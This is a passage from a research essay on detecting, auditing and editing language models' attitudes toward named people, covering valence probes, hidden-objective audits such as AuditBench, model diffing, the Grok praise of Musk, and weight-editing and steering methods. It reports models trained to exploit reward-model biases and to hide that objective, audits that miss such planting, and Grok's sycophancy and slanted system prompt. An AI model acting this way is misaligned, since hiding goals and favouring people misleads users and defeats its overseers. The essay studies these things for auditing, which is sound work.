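### Reading a bare name

For this test, the model reads only a name, such as "Angela Merkel". A regression then shows whether the name's position on the valence direction, *z*(*p*), predicts the attitude measured from the model's answers, *A*(*p*), beyond what party, fame and record predict:

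*A*(*p*) = *a* + *b* *z*(*p*) + *c* party + *d* fame + *e* record + error

Here "record" could be other models' ratings of a neutral summary of the person's deeds. If the model stores its verdicts, *b* should stay clearly positive. Shuffling the ratings among the names and repeating the analysis would show what results to expect by chance. With 50 people, a simple correlation below about 0.28 is indistinguishable from zero.

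The result could depend on which direction and layer the researcher chooses. Berg and Kaiser built their valence direction from first-person passages and suggest trying second- or third-person ones, which seem better suited to judgments of other people. To test the character hypothesis, the researcher would put a persona before the name and read the activation again. *Persona Perspectives* (2026), which had models adopt liberal and conservative viewpoints, found that representations consistent with the persona formed only in the second half of the layers. A reading from an early layer could therefore miss a persona's influence.

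Even after a positive result, the model might still be computing its verdict from facts about the person. It already gathers those facts as it processes the name, so it could form the verdict before it reaches any question.

No published study appears to have read valence from people's names alone. The closest study on politicians, by Kim and colleagues, measured ideology instead. *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025) probed the valence of ordinary words in a Llama model. Accuracy rose to about 90% with Chinese prompts, but with Dutch prompts it levelled off at 74% and fell to 59% in the last layer. A probe's failure in one language or at the last layer would therefore be weak evidence that the model stores no valence for a name.

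### Swapping valence between two people

The next test swaps only the valence components of two people's activations, as Tigges and colleagues did with film reviews. If a judge's activation is at 0.5 along the valence direction and a senator's is at −0.4, the swap moves the judge's to −0.4 and the senator's to 0.5. The researcher then asks the model to rate both people and to answer plain questions about them.

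The result is easier to interpret as a share of the original gap:

share transferred = (senator's rating after − before) / (judge's rating before − senator's rating before)

If the senator's rating rises from −0.3 to 0.1 and the judge's is 0.3, the share is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. The swap should not be scaled, because one ten times as large might change the rating even if the model doesn't normally use valence at the name.

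The two people should belong to the same party and be similarly famous. Swapping valence between two people who have equal valence should do nothing, and so should a swap of the same size along a random direction. A swap along the ideology direction would show whether politics explains the effect. Giving the senator's valence to an invented name is also a useful test, because the model has no facts about that person from which to derive a judgment.

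The closest published experiments seem to be the film-review swaps and Berg and Kaiser's work on fictional zones. Neither tested attitudes toward real people.

### Removing valence and checking the facts

The researcher should remove the senator's valence by setting it to the average for the control names, because zero on the direction may not be neutral. The researcher then checks the rating and the model's answers to perhaps 50 biographical questions. If the rating becomes neutral and the model still answers the questions correctly, it probably relied on an evaluation that is separable from the biographical facts.

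Some facts are themselves unfavourable or favourable, such as a fraud conviction or a Nobel Prize. The researcher should score these separately from neutral facts such as birthplaces, because an edit that erases only the conviction has still removed part of the record. The researcher should also check that the "unknown" feature stays inactive, since the model may give a neutral rating only because it no longer recognises the senator. The remaining controls are to apply the same removal to an invented name and to people of the same party and fame, and to remove a random direction instead.

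The closest published result is the plain biography of Sanders from Tam's altered model, but it is one completion of one prompt. Tam removed a partisan direction, not a valence direction. The published examples don't include the unaltered model's completion, which might also have said that Sanders represents Vermont. Removing the direction didn't reliably produce neutral text on other prompts, since the altered model still continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care".

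### Contradicting the deeds

The last test changes the reasons for the attitude without editing the activations. Suppose a model is cold toward a senator who took bribes. The researcher gives the model a dry court summary establishing that another official took the money, and asks for a new rating. If the model computes its attitude from the senator's record, the rating should rise.

An invented senator whose record in the prompt is the same can serve as a benchmark. Suppose the summary raises the invented senator's rating from −0.5 to 0.1, but the real senator's only from −0.5 to −0.35. The real senator's rating has moved 25% as far (0.15/0.6). This could be due to a stored verdict or to the model's failure to adopt the facts in the summary. GPT-J failed to adopt about a fifth of the contradictory facts that Hernandez and colleagues put in its prompts. The researcher should therefore first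 ask the model who took the bribes, and count only the cases in which its answer matches the correction.

A summary that clears a senator may also suggest that the user likes the senator, so the test should include a user who says they don't. Correcting an irrelevant fact, such as a birthplace, shows how much any added text shifts the rating. Rating people of the same party with clean records shows whether the summary makes the model warmer toward the whole party. Running the test on both famous and obscure senators would show whether ratings of famous ones are harder to change.

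Hernandez and colleagues' example of Euler is a distant precedent. Changing his profession in the model also changed his birthplace, but they didn't examine whether the model's attitude toward him became less favorable.

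## Auditing a model for an unwarranted or planted attitude

An audit of a model's attitude toward a person has to establish whether the person's record justifies the attitude and whether someone planted it deliberately. These questions need separate answers, because a developer could train a model to speak harshly of a convicted fraudster who deserves it, and a model could pick up a groundless dislike of a senator from its training text without anyone intending it.

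### A standard to audit against

A low opinion of a person can be warranted, as with a war criminal, so a low score can show a defect only after the auditor has stated what the score should have been.

One possible standard is neutrality. The argument for it is that millions of voters ask a handful of chatbots about candidates, and nobody elected the companies that run them. Philosophers developed the idea for states, but Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that its principles also apply to private actors such as AI developers. Neutrality would also spare the auditor from judging the politician.

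Fisher and colleagues conclude that full neutrality is impossible, because any treatment of a political topic takes some position, inaction can also favour a side, and models learn from text that people wrote and selected. Neutrality toward individuals would also mislead users if it meant describing a bribe-taker and an honest colleague in equally warm terms.

Part of the idea of neutrality is still usable if an auditor separates three kinds, following a distinction by the philosopher John Rawls that *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies to AI. Neutrality of effect, which Rawls thought impossible, would require a model's answers to leave every politician's standing unchanged. An accurate answer about a conviction fails that test. Neutrality of aim requires only that the developer doesn't set out to favour anyone, which an auditor might check in company records but not in the model. Procedural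 neutrality requires the same criteria for everyone, which an auditor can test by giving two people the same record. It allows a model to rate a criminal poorly as long as it rates comparable criminals equally poorly.

The best way to judge whether a model's attitude toward someone is unwarranted is to compare it with the model's attitudes toward similar people with similar records. The auditor has to choose those people, and the choice affects the result. A senator who took bribes looks bad compared with honest senators but ordinary compared with others who took bribes. Checking the attitude against a stated policy gives a clearer pass or fail, but a developer could write favouritism into the policy. An earlier version of the model is the best reference for finding a change, though the earlier version may have been the biased one.

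The baseline *A*(*p*) already subtracts the scores of control names, so comparing two versions is simple:

Δ*A*(*p*) = *A*new(*p*) − *A*old(*p*)

Suppose an update raises a senator's raw score by 0.35 and the controls' by 0.10. The senator's *A* has risen by 0.25. If each version's baseline has a margin of ±0.07 and the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10, so the change is probably real. It may still be warranted. For example, a court could have cleared the senator between the two versions' training cutoffs. Giving both versions the current record in the prompt would help to rule out that explanation.

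### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective planted in a model. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the model learned 52 false claims about reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model's resulting objective was to exploit these supposed biases, and further training taught it to hide that objective. Three of four teams of human auditors found it, and some of the auditing took tens of researcher-hours.

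Experiments with human teams are hard to repeat, since nobody can audit the same model twice without knowing the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the humans with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on conversations that showed the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

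The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The agent is a small model by current standards and often failed to follow up good evidence, so these figures reflect how usable the tools are more than how much information activations contain.

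No behaviour in either project concerned a named person. The closest in AuditBench are a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The second is a kind of favouritism that depends on who is asking. The agent rarely found this favouritism by chatting, and no tool that used activations helped. It found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. A model with a planted attitude toward a senator might similarly invent users who ask about that senator.

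### Comparing two versions

An auditor who has an earlier version can look for what changed instead of guessing what someone planted. Behaviour is the cheapest place to start. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real users, had another model list the differences, and grouped these into hypotheses. They tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts with two measures:

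- frequency = share of prompts on which the behaviour appears
- accuracy = share of those on which the predicted model shows it more

One model, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, gave harmful advice with an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. An attitude toward one senator would show up far less often. If one user prompt in a thousand mentioned the senator, a test set of 500 would contain an average of 0.5 such prompts, so the auditor has to write prompts about the senator and the controls. The auditor should also compare whole answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) points out that two models can agree on the first word and then differ in how they hedge or justify it.

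Logits can show a shift too small to change the words a model writes. Kocher and colleagues ran two versions on the same random web text and calculated, for each possible next token *v* after text *x*,

Δ(*v*, *x*) = logit in the new version − logit in the old version

Kocher and colleagues recorded the 100 tokens that gained most at each position and counted which ones recurred. On an open copy of the model with 52 planted claims, this method produced words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one claim mentions. They could match the words to at least a third of the claims, but they already knew what the claims were. Few auditors would guess from "math" alone the claim that reward models favour answers reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. The results also depended on the choice of text, as a claim about colour words in Spanish answers surfaced only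 with Spanish or multilingual text.

For a person, the natural adaptation is to use texts that end in the name:

*D*(*p*) = [mean Δ(praise) − mean Δ(blame)] at *p* − the same difference at control names

If praise words gain 0.8 and blame words 0.1 after the senator's name, and the same words gain 0.3 and 0.2 after the controls' names, then *D* = (0.8 − 0.1) − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.6. Nobody seems to have published this test, but it needs only two versions of the model with the same tokens and access to their logits.

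An auditor can next examine the model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. They then translated this average difference into words, and also added the difference to the activations while the model wrote. With the difference added, a model trained on false facts about baking began to write about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

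An AI agent given these results and allowed five questions to each version identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 questions but no access to activations did so for 39%. The closest case to a planted attitude was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the agent identified cats as the subject without asking any questions. None of the 33 models had a planted attitude toward a named person.

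This result is more encouraging for examining a model's internals than AuditBench's, but it depends on how narrow the training was. When Minder and colleagues mixed the baking documents and similar sets with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's average grade exceeded the one given for identifying the broad subject. The broad training that produces a chat assistant left few or no traces. The method might therefore catch a crude attempt to plant praise of a senator through thousands of flattering articles, but it would probably miss an attitude that arose gradually during general assistant training.

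*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns activation differences into sentences. For models trained to keep a word secret, the sentences included that word in most cases, even though the fine-tuned models wrote nothing.

### Features that join a name to praise

If the versions differ, the auditor can search for features that respond to the person's name together with praise or blame. A feature for the name alone shows recognition, and a feature for praise alone responds to everyone. To separate them, run four sets of texts, in which the senator (*S*) or a colleague (*C*) receives praise or blame, and calculate from each feature's activity *a*:

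*J* = [*a*(*S*, praise) − *a*(*S*, blame)] − [*a*(*C*, praise) − *a*(*C*, blame)]

Some invented activities show how this works:

| Feature | Senator praised | Senator blamed | Colleague praised | Colleague blamed | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator's name | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Praise of anyone | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Praise of the senator | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A high *J* is only a reason to investigate further, because any model trained on campaign leaflets could have a feature for praise of the senator. The feature becomes suspicious if it is active on neutral text about the senator, and more active there in the new version of the model than in the old one.

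Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, come closest to such a search, although they looked at countries, not people. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for two models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and reserved some features for each model alone. Qwen's features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the party feature changed Qwen's answer about Tiananmen Square from a refusal to propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. Doing the same to Llama had almost no effect.

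They also strengthened the features on prompts about other countries, and the model still brought up China or America. The equivalent check for a senator is to strengthen the feature while the model describes a colleague. If the model praises the colleague, the feature represents praise in general.

Minder and colleagues offer another way to confirm a finding. They replaced the new version's value along the average difference between the two versions with the old version's value, the same kind of swap Tigges and colleagues made with film reviews. This made all three small models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, so the models had been using the difference. An auditor could make the same change at the senator's name. If the excess warmth disappears and the controls' ratings don't change, the difference between versions probably carries the attitude.

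### Grok and Elon Musk

In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Musk extravagantly on the social network X. According to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk's Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James*, Grok frequently ranked Musk first in any field users named. X users saw many of the posts disappear. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had goaded Grok into the praise. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that he didn't explain how seemingly straightforward questions could be adversarial, and The Daily Beast found that many of the prompts were open-ended.

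Grok also rated Musk a better communist than Joseph Stalin, which an admirer of Musk would be unlikely to say. A favourable attitude should raise Musk's rank for virtues and lower it for vices, whereas a rule that Musk wins every comparison would raise it for both. The posts fit such a rule at least as well as they fit a favourable attitude. A single question about a vice would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

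The episode looks different depending on the reference chosen, and neither of the two comparisons here identifies its cause. VentureBeat reported that users who put Bill Gates's name into the same prompts often got far more critical answers, which is a crude comparison with a similar person. The change from an earlier version of Grok was very large. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Grok had been telling users that Musk was not a good person.

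The praise could have come from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before each conversation), from retrieval (text the model looks up while answering), or from the weights. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) reported that the praise appeared only in the version on X. The private chatbot favoured LeBron James. If both versions used the same weights, the weights alone can't explain the difference, but xAI may have used different models. The published system prompts had changed three days earlier, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the change caused the praise.

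Other episodes show that each route is possible. In February 2025 Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that an xAI cofounder confirmed this. An audit against those instructions would have found no fault with the model, so a developer's policy can't be the only standard.

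In July 2025, Grok 4 was searching X for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the model, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk and searched for their positions. In August 2026, Grok made false accusations against Musk and called for an assassination. Grok's output attributed this to injected text, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

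The July case involved both an inference by the model and a search, so testing one cause at a time could miss the problem. xAI's staff could instead keep the weights fixed and run every combination. With invented scores for warmth toward Musk, relative to comparable executives, the result might be:

| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Company's system prompt | 0.10 | 0.60 |

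Here neither the prompt nor the search has much effect alone, but together they produce a score of 0.60. A score of 0.60 in all four cells would suggest that the praise comes from the weights, and only then would it make sense to search the activations for its source.

xAI dealt with the July problem by changing the system prompt. Willison (2025) quotes the new wording, which tells Grok to "provide your own reasoned perspective". That a new prompt stopped the behaviour doesn't show that the old prompt caused it, just as a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that a fact was stored there.

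### False alarms and misses

Screening many people produces false alarms even with a good test. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 public figures, and the model has a planted attitude toward 20 of them. A test that catches 58% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce about 12 correct flags and 49 false ones. If the auditor repeated the test on the flagged names and the errors were independent, about 7 correct flags and 2 false ones would remain. The second test would remove most of the false flags but also lose about 5 real cases.

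AuditBench can't provide the false-alarm rate for this calculation, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Its results do show how false alarms arise. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models toward honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent pursued those faults, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

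Feature searches produce false leads too. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features their method assigned to only one model reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only for finding leads. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a variant for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, found no spurious differences between two identical copies of Llama. That test is easy because identical copies compute identical activations. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on different harmless texts would be a harder and more realistic test.

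It is harder to notice when an audit misses an attitude. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party feature every time they trained a crosscoder, but the American one in only four of five runs, so one unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a feature is absent. Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model with a hidden assumption that its user was female. Comparing the model's answers did not reveal the assumption, because it never appeared in them. An audit could miss a cold attitude toward a senator in the same way if the attitude affected only summaries of the senator's bills and the auditor never asked for one.

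Light retraining may expose some of these cases. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. The result shows whether the model already had the behaviour, even when ordinary tests find nothing. The auditor has to suspect the right behaviour but needn't know what triggers it. To test whether a model favours a senator, the auditor would also need to run the same training on praise of a comparable colleague as a control. The method has not yet been compared with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

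### Without access to the weights

Outsiders can also audit a model, since the most successful tools in AuditBench worked through text alone. Some of these tools require the auditor to begin the model's answer or drop the chat format, which a commercial chatbot may not allow. But anyone can swap names in a prompt, compare a company's products, and repeat the same questions after each update. Where a developer publishes its system prompts, as xAI does, outsiders can also date the changes and check whether a shift in attitude followed. They should save full answers with dates, because the Grok posts that would now be the best evidence have disappeared.

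If the developer also offers an interface without its own system prompt or search, an outsider can test whether the attitude appears there too. If it does, that would suggest the attitude comes from the weights, provided the interface runs the same model, which the outsider has to take on trust. An outsider can read the activations or restore an old version's values only if the developer cooperates or the model's weights are published.

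## Ways to edit the attitude, and how well they take

A developer who finds that a model has an unwarranted attitude toward a senator can rewrite a few of the model's weights, add a steering vector while it runs, store the correction in an external memory, or train it on better examples. Researchers have mostly tested these methods by changing the facts a model states or its general behaviour. The few tests that changed how a model evaluates one target used models that are now old.

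### Rewriting the weights

ROME treats one matrix in a feed-forward network as a lookup table. The network first turns the activation at the end of a name into a long list of numbers, the key *k*. The matrix *W* then turns the key into the layer's output, the value *v* = *Wk*, which carries what the layer adds about the person. Meng and colleagues change what the table returns for one key in three steps:

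1. Put the name after 50 short random openings, and average the keys at its last token.
2. Search for a value that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at the name.
3. Change *W* so that the key returns this value, with as little effect on other keys as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

*W*(new) = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Here *v* is the new value and *C* is the covariance of the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, which captures the directions that many keys share. Its role is easiest to see from what the edit does to a colleague with a different key, *j*. The layer's output for the colleague changes by this share of the change for the senator:

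share = (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*j*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Suppose keys have only two numbers, one that is the same for all politicians and one that differs between them. The senator's key is (2, 1) and the colleague's is (2, −1). Without *C*, the share would be (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 60%. If half of all keys look like the senator's and half like the colleague's, *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The share is then (1 − 1)/(1 + 1), or zero. Real keys have thousands of numbers and don't cancel so neatly.

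In a test on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts, ROME made the new answer more likely than the true one for 100.0% of the facts and 96.4% of rephrasings. For prompts about related subjects, the right answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Fifteen volunteers found text from the ROME-edited model more consistent with the new fact than text from a model edited by constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

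The edits also changed what models said beyond the edited fact. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. That counts as success when testing whether the new fact generalises, but as with REMEDI's edit to Euler, the same tendency could produce invented details about a senator.

### What to write when the target is a tone

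For Curie, the researcher supplies the word "medicine" as the new object, and the second step searches for a value that minimises

loss = −log *p*(new object) + *D*("[name] is a")

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the edit changes the model's probabilities for what follows "Pierre Curie is a". It is included so that the edited model still describes him as a person and a scientist.

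This formula works badly for attitudes. With the obvious target, a word such as "admirable", the loss keeps falling as the word becomes more likely, so nothing stops the search at mild approval. *D* can also preserve the attitude that the researcher wants to change, because a hostile model might complete "The senator is a" with "disgrace".

A better loss would use the valence *s*, calculated as before from the probabilities of the ratings 1 to 7:

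loss = (*s* − target)² + *D*(plain facts)

Suppose the senator's valence is −0.4 and the target is −0.1, the average for comparable senators. The first term starts at 0.09, reaches zero at the target, and would return to 0.09 if the search overshot to 0.2. The second term now covers prompts about the senator's birthplace, offices and votes. The ROME experiments did not test this proposed version, and it could teach the model to give better ratings while still writing hostile descriptions. The search should therefore include written answers as well as ratings.

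*CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to edit moral judgements of actions, mostly in GPT-2 XL. It takes the key from the last token of the phrase describing the action, as Meng and colleagues take it from the end of a name. Judging an action is more like judging a politician than recalling a birthplace is, but a model could work out its old verdict on a politician again from their party or career, which an action lacks. The benchmark of edits to public figures' opinions is closer to the case of politicians, but its edits change what the model says these people think, not how it rates them.

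### Many edits, or several to one person

A developer might want to correct the model's attitudes toward hundreds of people. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduces MEMIT, which makes many edits at once and spreads each over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each layer it calculates

Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

*K* holds the keys of all the new associations, and *R* holds the differences between the values those keys should return and the values they return now. *C* is again the covariance, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old associations get. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT only minimises the total squared error.

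MEMIT's looser rule helps when there are many edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's success rate was 98.9% and ROME's was 50.2%. ROME had begun to degrade at 32 edits. But with only a few edits, ROME's changes carried over better to rephrased questions, which favours ROME for correcting an attitude toward one senator. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that making MEMIT edits one after another also continuously worsened GPT-J's answers about neighbouring subjects.

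Changing an attitude may also require several edits about the same person. Suppose a researcher asks MEMIT, in two separate requests, to make the model see a senator as more honest and as less competent. The key comes from the name alone, so both requests have the same key. The table can return only one value for that key, so the least-squares solution ends up near the average of the two requested values, and neither change is fully made. Searching for a single value that satisfies both requests would be better.

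Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, add a safeguard. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, *K*₀, and find the directions in which those keys hardly vary. From these they build a matrix *P* that removes any part of an edit that would act on the collected keys:

Δ*PK*₀ = 0, so (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

In other words, the layer returns the same values for those facts as before. The full update is

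Δ*P* = *RK*ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *KK*ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

where *K*ₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which AlphaEdit also tries to leave alone, and *I* is the identity matrix. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches, 98.9% had succeeded, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT.

The protection is weaker than the equations suggest. Real keys vary at least a little in every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat directions with little variation as if they had none. The protection also covers only the collected keys. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the Llama 3 experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and matched the original success rate, but the score for related subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, about as far as in the original.

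If the 100,000 facts include some about the senator, *P* could also block part of the edit, so the researcher should leave the senator out of the sample. An earlier edit to the same senator also limits a later one, because the formula gives equal weight to keeping the old value and writing the new one for the same key. The second edit can therefore move the layer's output at most half as far as requested. A researcher whose first edit goes too far should restore the original weights and start again.

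Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit worked well in Qwen2.5 3B (99.8% success) but failed in Phi-3 (48.9%, barely above 46.4% before editing) and Gemma 2 (45.3%). They suspect that differences in how those two models arrange and rescale their layers break the method's assumptions. Success fell to about 49% in all four models that they edited 5,000 times, then recovered to 97.8% in GPT-J by 10,000 edits, for reasons they couldn't establish.

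A more worrying problem for work on attitudes is that the edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their scores were excellent. The scores compare the probabilities of two words, so they don't measure coherence. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused the incoherence. Either way, a high score on one-word answers doesn't establish that the edit worked, because an attitude shows mainly in what a model writes.

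### Steering only when the person comes up

Steering leaves the weights alone. The researcher collects questions about the senator, pairs each with a favourable and an unfavourable answer, and averages the differences between the activations to get a vector *d*. While the model runs, the researcher adds *d* at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *g* λ *d*

λ sets the strength, and *g* is a switch. To keep the push from reaching everyone the model discusses, the researcher can set *g* to 1 only at the senator's name, or only in conversations that mention the senator.

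An edit triggered by the person's name misses references like "the junior senator from Ohio", and may not affect what the model writes after "she" unless attention carries the change forward. An edit applied to the whole conversation catches these cases, but if the user asks the model to compare two senators, it makes the model warmer toward both. REMEDI is a precedent for the name-triggered approach, but only for editing facts.

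Even a well-placed vector may do little. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why steering works for some behaviours and not for others. Braun tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, including short-sightedness, which one question tested by offering $10 now or $100 in a week. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 new questions. Braun measured success by how much steering changed the gap between the logits of the two answers, and also counted how often it pushed the model the wrong way.

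Two properties of the training activations predicted success. One was agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and *d*. When the differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and backfired less often. The other was how well the two kinds of answer separated along *d*:

separation = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √[(variance⁺ + variance⁻)/2]

If favourable answers average 3 along the direction and unfavourable ones average 1, the separation is 2 when each group has a variance of 1, but 0.5 when each has a variance of 16. In the second case the two groups overlap heavily, and Braun's results suggest steering would be unreliable.

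Both numbers take little compute, so a researcher can use them before steering to check whether a model has a single direction for its attitude toward the senator. Suppose half the pairs concern the senator's honesty and half the senator's competence, and the two sets of differences are equally long and at right angles to each other. Their average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each set. Separate vectors for honesty and competence would then probably work better than one for general approval.

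Rewriting the examples may not fix a poor vector. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or sample answers. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Adding data also helps only up to a point, since about 150 pairs already gave a stable vector for most behaviours.

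Braun tested behaviours related to the assistant's own conduct and personality, not named people, using multiple-choice answers from a 2023 model. Increasing λ to strengthen a weak effect is risky, because strong steering can degrade the text.

### A memory outside the model

With steering, the researcher has to write the rule for when the edit applies. SERAC, a system introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), learns that rule from training. It adds three parts to an unchanged base model: a list of edits in plain words, a classifier that estimates the probability that a question falls under each edit, and a small second model. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the base model answers as usual. Otherwise the second model answers, using the question and the relevant edit as input.

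Their ConvSent task is one of the few direct tests of editing an evaluation. An edit names a topic and a sentiment, such as bananas and negative, and should change what a chatbot says about bananas and nothing else. Mitchell and colleagues gathered 15,989 topics and generated positive and negative opinions on each. There is no single right answer, so they scored an edit with a product:

success = σ(*L*right − *L*wrong) × min(1, exp(*L*right − *L*before))

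*L*right and *L*wrong are the edited model's average log-probabilities per token for opinions with the requested and the opposite sentiment. *L*before is the unedited model's average for the requested sentiment, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first factor rewards the requested sentiment, and the second penalises drifting off topic. If *L*right is −2, *L*wrong is −5 and *L*before is −2.5, the score is σ(3) × 1, or about 0.95.

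SERAC scored 0.991, while three alternatives scored between 0.494 and 0.506, about what a model with no preference between the two sentiments would get. SERAC also left answers on other topics unchanged, but the task included no deliberately confusing cases, such as a question about plantains after an edit about bananas. In a fact-checking task that included such hard cases, the classifier handled only 70.6% of the closely related but irrelevant claims correctly. Questions about a senator's spouse, party or main bill would probably be hard cases too.

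The chatbot in ConvSent had only 90 million parameters, so it lost little by handing a question to a second small model. With a current assistant, the same method would have a much weaker model answer every question about the senator. The edited answers also included invented reasons. One version of the chatbot wrote that it disliked bananas because it was allergic to them, and another wrote that it approved of vaccines because it had been vaccinating its children. An invented reason for disliking a senator could be defamatory.

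A simpler arrangement keeps the classifier but gives the edit to the base model as an instruction. When Mitchell and colleagues tried this on ConvSent, it scored 0.506, no better than chance. Their very small chatbot may have been bad at following instructions, since later results with larger models are much better.

### PersonalityEdit

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, built the PersonalityEdit benchmark on the idea behind ConvSent. Each edit should make a model express its opinion of one topic with a chosen trait (extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism), and the 2,000 topics include people. Asked about Justin Bieber after an edit toward neuroticism, GPT-J called his music a bit down and added that many people were more successful.

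They compared two methods that need training, SERAC and MEND (which learns to convert an example into a change of weights), with two that only use prompts. One of these gives an instruction, and the other, IKE, adds worked examples. A classifier then judged which trait the text showed:

| Method, in Llama 2 7B Chat | Likelihood score | Text shows the right trait |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 51.7 | No fluent text to judge |
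| MEND | 48.6 | 29.8% |
| IKE | 45.8 | 72.0% |
| Instruction | 35.3 | 68.5% |

Guessing among three traits would give about 33%. The likelihood score, which resembles the one in ConvSent, ranks the methods almost in reverse order of the quality of the text they produced. Mao and colleagues conclude that such scores are unreliable for edits to opinions, which should lower confidence in SERAC's 0.991, since it was measured with the same kind of score. However, the written examples that Mitchell and colleagues published do show the requested change.

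IKE's prompts changed answers on other topics far more than SERAC did, scoring 14.1 against 0.2 on the benchmark's measure of unwanted change. Using a classifier to add the prompt only when the topic comes up should reduce this.

An edit could change the personality trait an answer expresses without changing the attitude. For example, an agreeable answer and an extraverted answer about a city might both recommend a visit. To test attitudes, the benchmark would also need ratings of how favourable each answer is.

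### Training on examples

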